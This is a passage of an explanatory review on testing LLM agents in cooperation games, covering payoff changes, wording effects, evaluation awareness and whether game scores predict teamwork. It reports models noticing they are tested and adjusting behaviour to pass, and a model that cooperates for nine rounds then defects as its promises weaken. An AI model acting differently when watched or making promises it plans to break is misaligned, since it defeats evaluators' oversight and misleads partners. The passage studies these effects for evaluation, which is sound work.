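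Changing a game's payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong can help show whether an agent is responding to the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is always more profitable. In its version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. The paper tests fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each. A responder that maximises its points should reject 37 and accept 45, so one that accepts 37 is either answering as it would in the usual game or has some other aim.

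*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a possible disaster. The researchers vary the risk, check whether models choose actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the others do, and calculate the exact best response to partners with fixed behaviour. A model that contributes the same amount at every level of risk may help its group succeed, but its contributions don't show that it understood the incentives.

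Chan and colleagues found a related failure in older models. Telling a model that an interaction would happen once, or that it would repeat forever, made no significant difference to its choices. But the largest GPT-3 model cooperated much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma when told to act as a game theorist, so it could apparently find the selfish answer but didn't give it by default.

### Changes of wording

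Small changes in presentation can also affect the result. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of choices that maximised total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and three others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

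The order of the options also affects measured coordination. In a game where two players only had to choose the same option, they succeeded 85% of the time when both saw the options in the same order. Shuffling the order lowered their success rate by 10.5 points, so some of the apparent coordination came from picking whichever option was listed first.

Other experiments found less sensitivity. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a public goods game as a story about a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions, while the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69% in the original to 46% in the story. The paper treats this as support for its original finding, since o1-mini still cooperated far less than Llama. But the two prompts would give a tester quite different estimates of how often o1-mini free-rides.

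*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared two prompt styles across 41 models. Switching styles moved play by an average of only 0.007 on a scale from the best joint outcome to the selfish equilibrium, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the payoff-scaling experiment, the average cooperation rate of the five models varied by 15 points across payoff scales, while Grok's varied by 64. Testers should therefore report the effect of wording separately for each model.

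### Recognising famous games and tests

A model may have read thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its choice could be a remembered answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* does not name the game to the model and calls the actions "blue" and "yellow". This removes the most obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the pattern of payoffs. The benchmark with altered payoffs tests recognition directly by asking the model, outside the game, to name the game from its instructions. In another condition, the prompt names the game, which shows whether recognising it changes how the model plays.

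Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Perrault and Wilder searched 400 responses from each of three models for any mention that the situation might be a test or simulation. In the baseline condition, GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 19% of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated outright that the situation was an evaluation, the figures rose only to 46% and 29%. GPT Sol 5.6 mentioned it in 4 of its 400 responses.

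A model that has just been told it is being evaluated presumably knows this, even if it doesn't say so. Perrault and Wilder therefore treat the rates at which models mention being evaluated as a minimum for how often they know. Cobben and colleagues found signs in only 0.34% of reasoning records that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass, but choices in the other 99.66% may also have been affected. A tester can learn more by telling the model in some runs that it is being evaluated and comparing its choices with those in the other runs.

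### The case against more toy games

In the article for the Cooperative AI Foundation that lists agents' properties, Tilli argues that more experiments with games like the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She gives four reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much to support conclusions about complex situations. In complicated games, it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
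- Language models react strongly to framing, and they have probably seen the classic games in training.
- Models that are bad at pursuing goals may cooperate by mistake.
- Models may notice that an artificial scenario is a test.

Tilli's alternative is to measure properties one at a time, which would let a tester use many different tasks for each. For example, an earlier experiment found that models managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did, so a tester could measure how readily a given model reasons this way. Some of these tasks could look less like tests than a game does. Tilli would keep simulated scenarios to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes.

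The argument about incompetence is weaker for recent models, because most of them defect consistently in one-shot dilemmas when told to maximise their own points. The results with penalties still support the argument about framing.

Xie and colleagues argue for controlled games because failures in them are easier to diagnose. If a model fails in an open-ended simulation, many things could have gone wrong. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tester can check whether the model chose badly, misjudged its partner or communicated poorly. Researchers also know what game theory predicts in these games and how people usually play them.

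Tilli's proposal still needs games. Measuring an altruism weight requires choices with known payoffs, and measuring exploitability requires a partner that tries to exploit the agent. Both tests are small games, even if the tester disguises them as ordinary work. The argument against toy games is strongest against using one game's overall cooperation rate to predict an agent's behavior after deployment.

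### Do game scores predict anything else?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance in a more realistic task. They ran 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, through six games. In each game, two groups of five copies of a model played together, and they ran 50 simulations of the standard version.

- In Weakest-Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and gets twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own.
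- In Common Pool, players take tokens from a shared stock of 100. Whatever is left triples and is shared equally. If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30, and if everyone takes the maximum, each gets 10.
- Common Pool with sanctions also lets players pay to fine members of their own group.
- In O-Ring, players withdraw resources to do their part of a job, and one player who does nothing ruins the group's output.
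- In Public Goods, players divide tokens between themselves, their group and everyone.
- In Collective Risk, the players must contribute 100 tokens in total or face a 50% chance of losing their savings.

The same models then worked in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents, sharing one budget, prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote the report. Across 17,388 runs, GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each score changed when a model's average behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for model size, three capability benchmarks and other factors.

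| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Tokens taken in Common Pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Tokens taken with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Withdrawals in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contributions to own group in Public Goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Contributions in Collective Risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

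Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is measurable and distinct from general ability. The table gives only limited support for this. Models that made more effort in Weakest-Link wrote more accurate but less complete reports, and models that gave more to their group in Public Goods wrote less accurate ones.

O-Ring is the only game whose results point in the same direction for all three scores, but withdrawing less isn't always more cooperative. The best joint outcome requires each player to withdraw 6 units, and if everyone withdraws nothing, both groups fail. The average withdrawal therefore can't distinguish a model that avoids waste from one that doesn't do its share.

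The statistics are also a reason for caution. A change of 0.651 is implausibly large for a score from 0 to 1. The estimated change for nearly the same behaviour in the version with sanctions is −0.520, so the two estimates may largely offset each other. When the researchers estimated the models' behaviour in the games separately from the report scores, the two figures shrank to 0.418 and −0.261. The analysis also treats 3,473 combinations of model and conditions as separate evidence, though the game scores differ only between the 41 models. A stronger test would predict the results of models left out of the analysis.

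Prompting models to think about what others believed and wanted moved their play in the games closer to the best joint outcome, but in the science task it improved only the completeness of the reports. Unlike in a mixed-motive game, all the agents in the science task were working toward the same report, so the task could show which models make good teammates but not which would treat a rival's agent fairly.

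The games are quick enough to use for screening. One run of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. About 20 simulations gave fairly stable scores.

### Adding reasoning and messages

Xie and colleagues score an agent's choices, stated reasoning and messages separately to learn more from each game. They tested 11 models and 50 people on all 24 games, with and without communication. The models played 50 episodes for each pairing and condition. Simple formulas score the choices, while Claude Opus 4.5 rates the reasoning and sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as promise, threat or concession.

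In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking played GPT-5.1 in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the final round known to both players. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Rounds | Cooperative choices | Concern for others in reasoning | Self-interest in reasoning | Strength of commitments in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
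| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi's choices gave almost no warning before round 10, but its reasoning became more self-interested and its promises vaguer. A tester could also have discovered the defection by playing the last round. Reading the reasoning is more useful when the defection would do real harm, or when the agent doesn't expect the relationship to end during the test.

Most of the benchmark's scores measure social skill, which a selfish agent may also have. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 pro scored 96 for reasoning and 79 for messages, while people scored 82 and 89. The reasoning score rewards skills such as planning ahead and modelling the partner, so a high score doesn't imply good intentions. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that stated reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

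One proposed check is whether disagreement between the three scores predicts observable events, such as a broken promise or a defection near the end of a match. This check is partly circular if the scores and the events come from the same match, because breaking a promise already lowers the message score. To avoid this, a tester could calculate the scores from early rounds or other games and see whether they predict which agents later break their promises.
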